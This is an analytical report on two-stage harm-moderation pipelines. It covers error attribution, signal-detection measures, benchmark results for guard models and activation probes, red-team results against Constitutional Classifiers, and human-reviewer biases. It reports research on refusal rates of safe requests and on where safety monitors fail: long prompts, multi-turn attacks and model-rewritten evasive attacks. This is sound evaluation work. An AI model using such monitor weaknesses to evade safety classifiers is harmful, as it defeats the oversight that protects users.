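All 500 false confirmations began as false alarms, so a first-failure count would attribute every one to the flagger, even though the judge should have cleared them. Substitution would count each error twice, because replacing either the flagger or the judge with a perfect one would remove all 500.

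The Shapley value assigns 250 errors to each stage, because perfecting either stage first removes all the errors and leaves none for the other to remove. This even split doesn't measure the quality of the stages. It would be the same if the flagger flagged half of all harmless items and the judge wrongly upheld only one in 1,000 of those flags.

A convention can settle which stage an error belongs to. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), the first stage gathers every part of a database that a query might need, and the second narrows the selection. The paper counts missing candidates as first-stage errors, but not extra ones. By the same logic, all 500 false confirmations count as the judge's errors. This is reasonable if the operator has deliberately set the flagger to flag too much, but it shouldn't stop anyone from reducing the flagger's false alarms if that is easier than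 improving the judge.

Comparing available upgrades is more informative than comparing perfect stages. Suppose a new flagger would cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 2.5%, and a new judge would wrongly uphold 0.2% of harmless flagged items instead of 1%. The new flagger alone would cut false confirmations to 250, the new judge alone to 100, and both together to 50. By Shapley value, the flagger accounts for 150 of the 450 errors removed and the judge for 300. These figures assume that the new flagger doesn't leave the judge with items that are harder to judge on average, which the operator would have to check.

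### Would the judge catch what the flagger missed?

The figure of 45 for a perfect flagger assumes that the judge would uphold 90% of the items the flagger missed, as it does for flagged items. This assumption is probably too optimistic, because the two stages tend to miss the same items.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured this kind of overlap between a cheap model that scores text and the stronger models that back it up. The stronger models repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of the cheap model's most confident errors, against a baseline of 33.6% to 63.7%. If the judge repeated the flagger's misses at that higher rate, it would catch only 4 to 10 of the 50. But most misses in the example score just below the threshold, where the flagger is least certain, so the judge should catch more.

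The correlated-score model from the section on signal detection gives an intermediate figure. If the two stages' scores for harmful items correlate at 0.49, the judge would uphold about 58% of the items the flagger missed. The table shows how this recall changes the results.

| Judge's recall on items the flagger missed | Misses removed by a perfect flagger | Flagger's Shapley value | Judge's Shapley value |
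|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 45 | 47.5 | 97.5 |
| 58% | 29 | 39.5 | 105.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 27.5 | 117.5 |

The first-failure count is 50 for the flagger and 95 for the judge in every row. In the bottom row, improving the flagger alone would prevent almost none of the misses, even though the count assigns about a third of them to it.

The operator can check directly how the judge would handle missed items by mixing harmful items found in random samples of unflagged traffic into the judge's normal queue and counting how many the judge upholds. A human judge shouldn't know which items these are, because people tend to demand more evidence when nothing has flagged an item. If the judge normally sees the flagger's score, or the system adds the two scores together, the test also needs a realistic substitute for the low score that caused the miss.

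The main difficulty is finding enough missed items. The sampling plan in the previous section finds four or five per million. If the judge upholds three out of four, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 19% to 99%. Nine rounds of sampling would yield about 40 missed items. If the judge upheld 23 of them, the interval would be roughly 41% to 73%. Giving extra weight to items from far below the threshold would make it somewhat wider. User reports would supply more items, but the judge's recall is probably higher on these than on other missed items, because a person has already recognised them as harmful.

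Some errors also arise in the hand-off between stages. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that splitting a task between stages lowered language models' accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points, with the model and the stages' instructions held fixed. The paper traces the loss to later stages not seeing the original problem. On one set of maths problems, giving them filler text instead of the original problem recovered none of the lost accuracy. A judge that receives one flagged message without the surrounding conversation could fail for the same reason. A first-failure count would attribute that error to the judge, so the operator should rerun a sample of false dismissals with the full conversation before paying for a better judge.

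### Wrong categories

The judge also puts 86 of the 855 harmful items it upholds in the wrong category. A confusion table shows which categories it mixes up, with the true category in the rows and the judge's choice in the columns. Suppose the categories are three levels of severity.

| True severity | Judged mild | Judged moderate | Judged severe | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild | 460 | 35 | 5 | 500 |
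| Moderate | 24 | 224 | 7 | 255 |
| Severe | 3 | 12 | 85 | 100 |

The judge rates 39 items too low and 47 too high. It makes sense to total these separately, as with misses and false confirmations.

Severity weights show how much each error matters. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, counts one moderate harm as 8 mild ones and one severe harm as 24. If the penalty for rating an item too low is the difference between the two weights, calling a severe item moderate carries a penalty of 16 and calling it mild carries 23. The penalties for the 39 ratings that were too low then total 429, and 15 severe items account for 61% of that. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, those items would account for 43%.

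Such weights are partly arbitrary. The NOHARM team chose its weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, changing from equal weights to 1, 3 and 9 barely altered the ranking of methods. On one dataset, though, the change roughly halved the share of the work the methods could do within a fixed error limit. An operator should therefore report results under several sets of weights.

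A common summary, quadratic-weighted kappa, penalises each error by the square of the number of levels between the judge's rating and the true one. It equals 1 minus the total penalty divided by the total expected by chance. For the table above, that is 1 − 110 ÷ 819, or 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. But kappa penalises ratings that are too high and too low equally.

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) shows how a system can detect harm well and still grade it badly. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, from indirect mentions up to an attempt or immediate danger. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86. Its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.40. Of the 123 posts the psychiatrist placed in the second-highest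 level, the tool placed 69 in the highest, an error that could overwhelm an emergency team. The tool wasn't designed to grade risk. The researchers also set the cut-offs between levels by hand, and better cut-offs might narrow the gap.

Errors can also lean towards leniency. *DariMis* (2026) tested misinformation detection in Dari-language videos. A model labelled misinformation as true in only 2.5% of its errors, but as partly true in 29.1%. For a platform that removes misinformation but leaves up partly true videos, both kinds of error are misses.

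Severity weights can also change the split between the stages. Suppose 15 of the 50 items that the flagger missed and 5 of the 95 that the judge dismissed are severe, and the rest are mild. If each mild item has a weight of 1 and each severe item a weight of 24, the weighted loss is 395 for the flagger and 210 for the judge. The flagger then accounts for 65% of the weighted loss but only 34% of the missed items.

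### Mistakes and unclear policies

Some of the judge's apparent mistakes are cases where the policy supports more than one answer. To find them, several experts can label the same items independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. If the experts all give the same answer and it differs from the judge's, the judge made a mistake. If they are split, replacing the judge won't help until someone clarifies the policy. The experts should also label a sample of items the judge got right. If they disagree with one another just as often on those, unclear rules probably aren't causing the errors.

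*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons experts may disagree: they misunderstand the task, read an ambiguous rule differently or hold different values. Better training can fix a misunderstanding, and clearer wording can fix an ambiguous rule, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count. The paper fits a simple model to each person's past labels to show which features of a text, such as a mention of weapons, lead that person to call it unsafe.

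Agreement can be very low on disputed posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers examined cases where two AI models had reached different decisions under the rules of the social network Bluesky. The researchers' kappa on which decision was better was 0.27. By contrast, when three psychiatrists used Krishnan and colleagues' written definitions to rate 20 posts, no two ratings of a post differed by more than one level. The comparison is loose because the psychiatrists rated a random sample, while the researchers examined only posts on which the models had disagreed.

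*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) estimated how often unclear rules explain apparent errors on Reddit. In 6,760 cases, a model's decision differed from the human label. The study classed 19.4% of these as model errors and found that the written rules could support the model's decision in the other 80.6%. The 80.6% is an upper limit on the share due to ambiguity, because it includes cases where moderators applied unwritten norms. The auditor was also a language model, and it checked only whether a decision was defensible, an easier standard than choosing the best one. In a check on 30 cases, people's ratings correlated with the auditor's signal at 0.66.

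A second test in the same study gives stronger evidence that wording matters. The auditor reviewed the same 37,286 decisions from one forum three times, and only the level of detail in the rules changed. With rule titles alone, it found that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases. That fell to 8.8% with short descriptions added and to 7.4% with the full text. An operator can run the same test on a judge's errors. If an error disappears when the judge receives the full rules, the original instructions caused it.

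*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) weights each error by how strongly the annotators agreed, instead of sorting errors into two groups. The weight is the absolute value of ln[(yes votes + 1) ÷ (no votes + 1)]. An error on an item with a 10–0 vote has a weight of 2.40, about seven times that of an error on a 6–4 vote. The weighted error rate is the total weight of a classifier's errors divided by the total weight of all items. For one classifier of toxic comments, the ordinary error rate was 5.3% and the weighted rate was 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on disputed comments.

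Disputed items can also distort the division between stages, especially if borderline content tends to reach the judge. Suppose experts disagree about 40 of the judge's 95 false dismissals but only 5 of the flagger's 50 misses. That leaves 55 clear-cut errors for the judge and 45 for the flagger, so much of the judge's apparent weakness comes from an unclear policy.

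## Tests of automated flaggers and judges

Most published tests of harm classifiers report how often a model is right, which depends on both its discriminability and its threshold. An operator needs to know the two separately, because moving a threshold is easy, while improving discriminability usually takes a better model. Several studies from 2026 measure both.

### What prompts and settings change

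*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested whether instructions make a chatbot better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones or just more likely to refuse. The study used 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Each prompt stated one of eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, at one of three levels of detail. Ten open-weight models answered the same 850 requests under every prompt, and three commercial models answered 28 to 30 requests each. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. A refusal counted as a verdict of "harmful", so refusing an unsafe request was a hit and refusing a safe one was a false alarm.

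The choice of model mattered far more for d′ than the choice of prompt. Among the ten open-weight models, average d′ ranged from 1.0 to 3.0. The priority set by the prompt explained about 8% of the variation in d′ that the other factors did not explain, and 29% of that in c. Average c fell from 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with the study's average d′ of 2.37, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, but hardly changed d′.

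An operator whose judge dismisses too many harmful items can therefore expect a stricter prompt to reduce these errors but increase false confirmations. But a refusal is only a rough stand-in for a judge's verdict, because a model that recognises a harmful request and offers a safe alternative counts as having missed it. The longest prompts were also only two or three sentences long. In O'Herlihy and Català's test on Reddit, giving a model the full rules made fewer decisions ambiguous, so a complete written policy might improve discriminability where these short prompts did not.

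The results for the commercial models are much less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ in the study, 4.1, but only eight of the 28 requests that every model answered were unsafe. A small language model also sorted the responses into refusals and other replies. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses from the commercial models.

Changing a judge's temperature is a less reliable way to move its threshold, because it also changes discriminability. Cacioli found this by having three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures. He measured a model's evidence that its answer was correct by the average log-probability it gave the words of that answer. The area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest temperature and the highest, whereas it would have stayed constant if temperature moved only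 the threshold. The criterion c also rose.

Higher temperatures changed which answers the models gave and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and one model's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. This is only indirect evidence about harm judges, because these models were assessing their own answers rather than someone else's content. Cacioli also tried prompting the models to be cautious. Unlike most of Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts, this barely moved the threshold and slightly reduced discriminability, so a prompt's effect may depend on the task.

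When a judge answers a yes-or-no question, the operator can avoid the temperature problem by reading the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling an answer. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant then changes the probabilities but not their order, so the ROC curve stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used this method to correct overconfident content moderators. It reduced the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdicts.

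Other methods move the threshold with almost no change in discriminability. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 open models on whether an action was warranted, for example whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. It identified a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponded to acting. Adding this direction while the model ran moved the threshold without a significant change in discriminability, and so did training a model to imitate its own adjusted copy. On a separate test of when to call a software tool, the adjustment raised one Mistral model's rate of calls from 37% to 55% and lowered c from 0.39 to −0.13. The model's accuracy fell by three percentage points, so the adjustment can move the threshold too far.

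Default thresholds can be quite arbitrary. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one was biased against acting and the other towards it. In four other models, most of the apparent caution was a bias towards the word "No". When Dong and colleagues reworded the question so that "No" meant acting, this bias pushed the models towards action. None of these tests involved harmful content, but a judge that answers yes or no could have the same bias. An operator who upgrades a judge should remeasure both of its error rates, even if the new version has the same size and accuracy.

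### Safety-Flag

Hu combined seven existing benchmarks into one test with about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The items include toxic statements, unsafe requests to chatbots and everyday moral judgements. Hu tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards, which are models trained for moderation. Every model chose between "flag" and "do not flag" on the same items.

The table gives the published error rates and approximate values of d′ and c calculated from them. The last column estimates how many harmless items each model would flag if an operator moved its threshold to reach 95% recall, assuming the simple normal model. The last four rows are dedicated guards, which Hu did not score on the moral judgements.

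| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | d′ | c | Harmless items flagged at 95% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.4 | −1.2 | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 1.7 | 0.2 | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 2.0 | −0.4 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 2.3 | −0.2 | 27% |
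| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 1.9 | 0.0 | 42% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 34% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 2.4 | −0.1 | 24% |

Neither Llama-3.1-8B nor OLMo-2-7B would be a good flagger, because Llama flags too many harmless items and OLMo misses too many harmful ones. At these rates, Llama would keep 923 of the 1,000 harmful items in the running example but send the judge about 848,000 of the million items, saving very little work. OLMo would send only about 98,000 but miss 541 harmful items. OLMo separates harmful from harmless items better, so changing its threshold would be more useful. Even so, it would have to flag about two thirds of harmless items to reach 95% recall.

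WildGuard comes closest to what a flagger needs. It catches 89% of the harmful items and would catch 95% if it flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Its score may be somewhat inflated because its training data overlap with one of the benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B is almost as good, but it has more than four times as many parameters, which matters because a flagger has to process every item.

Hu calculates that OLMo's errors do the least total damage when harmful content is rare, because false alarms then outnumber misses. That makes sense for a classifier that acts alone, if a false alarm is about as bad as a miss. A flagger's false alarm usually leads only to a review, so the same calculation for a flagger would give much more weight to OLMo's misses.

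The answer format also affected the results. In the main test, models answered "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to leave it. Hu swapped the letters for four models on three of the benchmarks. On one of them, Llama's false-positive rate fell from 68% to 36% and its miss rate fell from 21% to 12%, which raises its d′ from 0.3 to 1.5. Its overall d′ of 0.4 may therefore depend a lot on the choice of letters. On the moral judgements, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, but its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%, which moves its c from about 1.4 to −1.3.

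By contrast, rewording the instruction reversed the direction of a model's errors in only one of 12 comparisons. An operator should settle on the answer format before setting a threshold, and test both answer orders if the model has to pick a letter.

Some misses come from a difference in policy. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark with 14 categories. An operator whose rules resemble ShieldGemma's would see far fewer misses than the table shows.

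### From benchmark items to live traffic

Half of the Safety-Flag items are harmful, so precision on the benchmark is much higher than it would be on a real platform. Gemma-2-9B's error rates give a precision of 77% on the benchmark. If only one item in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would give 0.3%. Operators can calculate precision for their own platform's rate of harm, because recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common harm is.

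A flagger's measured error rates and d′ depend on which harmful and harmless items the test contains, and no formula corrects for that. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used nine datasets to test monitors built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their preferred monitor, a probe on the chatbot's internal activations, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attacks. With the same probe and threshold, d′ for those attacks is therefore about 3.8 against the ordinary requests and 2.9 against the look-alikes.

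Benchmarks such as XSTest contain many harmless items that look harmful, so they probably exaggerate how many false alarms a flagger would raise on ordinary traffic. They are better suited to testing a judge, because the flagger sends the judge many items of that kind. However, the harmless items that a researcher wrote may differ from the ones that a particular flagger sends to the judge.

Text length mattered even more in these tests. One probe design missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks in very long prompts. A simpler probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 14% and 99%. A short harmful passage barely changes the average score of a long prompt. The preferred design takes the highest score from any short stretch of text and missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts. However, it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks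 that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

A single overall score can hide such failures. The probe that missed 88% of long attacks had an overall error of 3.5%. Kramár and colleagues calculated that figure as a weighted average in which a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss rate. These weights are sensible for choosing a threshold, since attacks are rare, but an operator whose users often submit whole codebases would need separate results for long prompts.

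### Cheap flaggers in front of strong classifiers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's own computations could provide a flagger that needs little extra computing power. As a chatbot processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The paper compared such probes with a slightly more compute-intensive method that reuses almost the whole chatbot and retrains a copy of its last layer to detect harm.

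The monitors were trained on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The retrained layer used about 4% as much compute as the chatbot and performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. The best probes performed somewhere between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%, and the least compute-intensive of these probes used about 0.1%. Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so the compute figures for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative.

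Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then put each low-compute monitor in front of a classifier as large as the chatbot itself. With the retrained layer or the best probe as the flagger, the pair used less than a tenth as much compute as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of performance. At some thresholds, the pair performed slightly better. The researchers attribute this to errors that don't overlap. The flagger filtered out many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few of the harmful prompts that the large classifier would have caught.

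The study plots an ROC curve for each monitor alone but gives each pair only a single score, the area under the curve at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. That score doesn't show how many harmful prompts the flagging stage missed, so readers can't use it to divide the pair's misses between the stages. Some of the test prompts also came from people who had been trying to defeat other classifiers. Someone targeting the probe itself might fool it much more easily than these results suggest.

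Kramár and colleagues gave their flagger, a probe, two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, and the system treats those that score above the upper one as attacks. Only requests that score in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either model alone. A cheaper setting also did better than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that the pair has a lower error than Flash alone is weaker than the evidence that it saves money.

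With two thresholds, the judge can't correct the flagger's most confident mistakes. A harmless request that scores above the upper threshold leads immediately to a wrongful action, as when Meta's software deletes a post without review. The product rules then apply only to requests between the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues report each model's errors on every dataset but only the weighted total for the pair, so the test doesn't show how often a confident mistake by the probe decided the outcome.

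Sending doubtful items to a judge works well only if the flagger is unsure about the items it gets wrong. In Hu's data on the models in Safety-Flag, Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 17% on all items and 8% on the half it was most confident about. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was confident about many of its mistakes. Sending OLMo's doubtful items to a judge would therefore leave many of its errors uncorrected.

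### Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers++, the Anthropic system discussed earlier, puts a probe in front of a separate classifier and has also run on live traffic. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude while Claude writes its answer. It scores each token and keeps a running average, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with little weight on the parts of an exchange where it detects no sign of harm.

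The second classifier is a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. The scores are logits, the logarithms of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so adding them resembles multiplying likelihood ratios. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, equal weights were close to the best. The researchers chose those weights on the same exchanges they used to score the pair, so the pair's results look slightly better than they would on new data.

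Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack such systems, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. Fewer attacks succeeded against the probe and the small classifier together than against the two separate classifiers.

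These correlations come only from attempted attacks, so they don't show whether the probe and the classifier also make different mistakes on harmless exchanges, which matters more for wrongful refusals. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If the second classifier also flags such requests, a large share of the false confirmations would come from scientists' and students' requests.

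Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored real exchanges but didn't act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of it, or about one escalated exchange in 110.

The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the flagger's false-positive rate is about 5.5%, and the final decision's false-positive rate on escalated exchanges is at most about 0.9%. Neither figure measures recall, because a system could produce both whether it caught every harmful exchange or none.

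The evidence on recall comes from people whom Anthropic paid to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when a single approach succeeded on more than five of the questions. The table shows their results for four systems. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, on the assumption that failures occur independently.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
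|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The rate of serious failures was almost the same with a cheap flagger in front of the classifier (0.00878 per thousand attempts) as without one (0.00885). But these rates are based on only five and two failures respectively, so the true rate with the flagger could be anywhere from a sixth of the rate without it to ten times as high. The researchers also changed the underlying models, the test questions and the payments between the two tests. The result makes a catastrophic loss of recall unlikely, but it can't establish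 that the flagger caused no loss.

The apparent advantage of the first change, from separate classifiers to one that reads the whole exchange, is also uncertain. If the two systems were equally good, the shorter test would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The final version's single failure is even weaker evidence. The drop in additional computing is much better established, with the final version needing 3.5% as much as the oldest system.

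The study reports an escalation rate for the flagger and a refusal rate for the system, but no recall for either stage at the thresholds used on live traffic. It also doesn't show whether the flagger or the judge missed each of the two-stage version's five failures, which are few enough to be worth tracing individually.

### Images and video

Engineers at TikTok tested a two-stage system for finding videos that break the platform's rules (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Filter-And-Refine*). The flagger compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk examples and sends similar videos to the judge. The judge, a model built around a 7-billion-parameter language model, looks at the video, answers yes or no, and gives a probability.

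For the offline test, human annotators labelled a random sample of 50,000 videos that the flagger had passed on. The judge's area under the ROC curve was 0.88, compared with 0.65 for a conventional classifier. Under the simple normal model, these areas correspond to d′ values of about 1.6 and 0.6. Both values are low partly because the flagger had already removed the easy cases. Varying the model's temperature between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference, as expected when the system uses a probability instead of a randomly chosen answer.

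The live test compared the new system with the existing one on 12 kinds of violation. The flagger discarded 97.5% of videos. The number of actions rose by 41% on average, ranging from 22% to 66% depending on the violation, and precision improved by 19%. Since the new system took more actions and a larger share of them were correct, it must have found considerably more violations than the existing one.

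Wang and colleagues don't report the flagger's recall, so we don't know how many violations it still misses. No annotator labelled a sample of the discarded videos. A flagger that caught 95% of violations could produce the same offline scores as one that caught 30%, as long as they passed on similar mixtures of videos. The researchers acknowledge that the flagger can miss harmful content. A flagger that looks for similarity to known examples seems most likely to miss new kinds of violation. The live test couldn't reveal those misses either, because it counted only the videos on which a system acted.

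*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the first stage alone and for both stages together. The paper is a company's account of its own child-safety product, tested on 1,054 images, 683 of which were sexual content that it should catch. The first stage classifies the image and lists the objects in it. The second stage extracts any written text and gives the text and the list of objects, but not the image, to a language model.

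The first stage alone missed 75 unsafe images and wrongly flagged 133 safe ones. With the second stage added, the system missed 73 and wrongly flagged 123. The second stage also checks unflagged images that contain text, so the system's recall can exceed the first stage's. But accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, while the time per image rose from 12 to 120 milliseconds.

The improvement is probably small because the second stage receives little new information. If the object list is wrong, the language model cannot check it against the picture, so it tends to repeat the first stage's mistakes. Panchal and colleagues also tested 44 images in which any harm was mainly in the writing. The language model had evidence of its own for these images, and the full system caught all 25 unsafe ones but also flagged eight of the 19 safe ones.

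## Experiments with people who judge machine flags

A human judge can look at the whole item, unlike the language model in the child-safety system. But a person's threshold may shift with the mix of items in the queue, and seeing the machine's verdict can sway their decision. A human judge's measured error rates therefore depend heavily on the test conditions.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these terms because they describe behaviour an observer can count, whereas trust must be inferred.

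People who get repeated false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Its size varies a lot. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which frequent false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which compliance hardly changed.

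Moderators must give a verdict on every item in the queue, so they can't ignore a flag the way a driver can ignore a beep. The cry-wolf effect would more likely appear as a habit of clearing items after a quick glance. Such a habit could easily form in the running example, where 53 of every 54 flags are false alarms.

A judge who sees only flagged items can still rely too much on the flags. A flag often points to one part of an item, such as a sentence in a long conversation, and the judge may then skim the rest. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching medical images missed far fewer cancers when a computer's cue marked the right spot, but that they relied on the cue too much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that people are more likely to stop checking properly when the automation is highly reliable. A more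 precise flagger could therefore make judges less careful with the parts it didn't mark.

### When harmful items are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered displays for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect in searches of mammograms and X-rayed baggage.

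The cause is mainly a stricter threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised effect of 1.8), but there was no detectable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, 2% to 5% of items were targets, close to the 1.9% of items that are harmful in the example's queue.

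Suppose the operator measured the judge's 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate on a test set that was half harmful. If d′ stays constant, the rise in misses that Wolfe and colleagues found corresponds to an increase of 0.95 in c. The table shows how the same shift would affect the judge in the real queue.

| | Threshold unchanged | Threshold shifted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's recall | 90% | 63% |
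| Judge's false-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful items upheld | 855 | 598 |
| False dismissals | 95 | 352 |
| False confirmations | 500 | 26 |
| System precision | 63% | 96% |

An operator who looked only at precision would think the judge was excellent.

Signal detection theory recommends being stricter when harm is rare, provided the harm from each type of error stays the same. Between these two sets, it recommends an even larger shift than this judge made, about 1.1. But if a missed harmful item is eight times as bad as a wrongful removal, the ratio used earlier, this judge was already too strict on the balanced test. Shifting further means missing 257 more harmful items to avoid 474 wrongful removals, which is a bad trade at that ratio. A judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in the real queue would seem too quick to remove items on the balanced test, with a recall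 of about 99% and a false-positive rate of about 8%. Hiring or certifying reviewers by their accuracy on balanced tests could therefore select the wrong people.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva that closely resembles a two-stage classifier. People first picked the object most like the target, then decided whether it really was a target. Preselecting the object did not remove the low-prevalence effect, which reappeared in the second decision.

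The cry-wolf effect and the low-prevalence effect are hard to tell apart when a judge sees only flagged items, because the flagger's precision is then also the base rate of harmful items in the queue. Both effects make the judge more likely to clear items. Lowering the flagging threshold strengthens both, because it makes harmful items rarer in the queue.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where a target appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If moderation reviewers miss harmful content for the same reason, shorter shifts would help more than telling them to be stricter about harm.

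### When rarity widens the idea of a threat

Levari and colleagues (2018) found what looks like the opposite effect. They showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

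Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and others in which people who received no feedback widened the rarer category, while people who were told after each answer whether it was right became stricter. Someone who keeps answering "no" may begin to doubt their idea of the target unless feedback keeps confirming that "no" is correct. In the combined search studies, feedback after every trial also made the low-prevalence shift considerably larger.

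The widening is much weaker in practical tasks. It was small in a study of skin lesions. When people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells without feedback, the usual shift towards strictness disappeared, but there was no reliable widening in its place. The blood-cell result held for both experts and novices.

Moderators who seldom learn whether a decision was right are closer to the no-feedback condition, so the table above probably overstates the shift for them. Some could shift the other way, which would add many wrong confirmations because the queue contains so many harmless items. If the example judge's c fell by 0.3, the judge would catch 41 more harmful items but wrongly confirm about 570 more harmless ones.

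### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) directly compared reviewers with and without machine flags on AI-generated video ads, in which products often have garbled labels or extra parts. AI models flagged suspected faults, and reviewers accepted or rejected each flag. With flags, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same 60 ads without flags marked it as wrong in 26% on average. One of the two had also reviewed the ads with flags two weeks earlier, and had marked 57% of scenes then, compared with 19% without flags.

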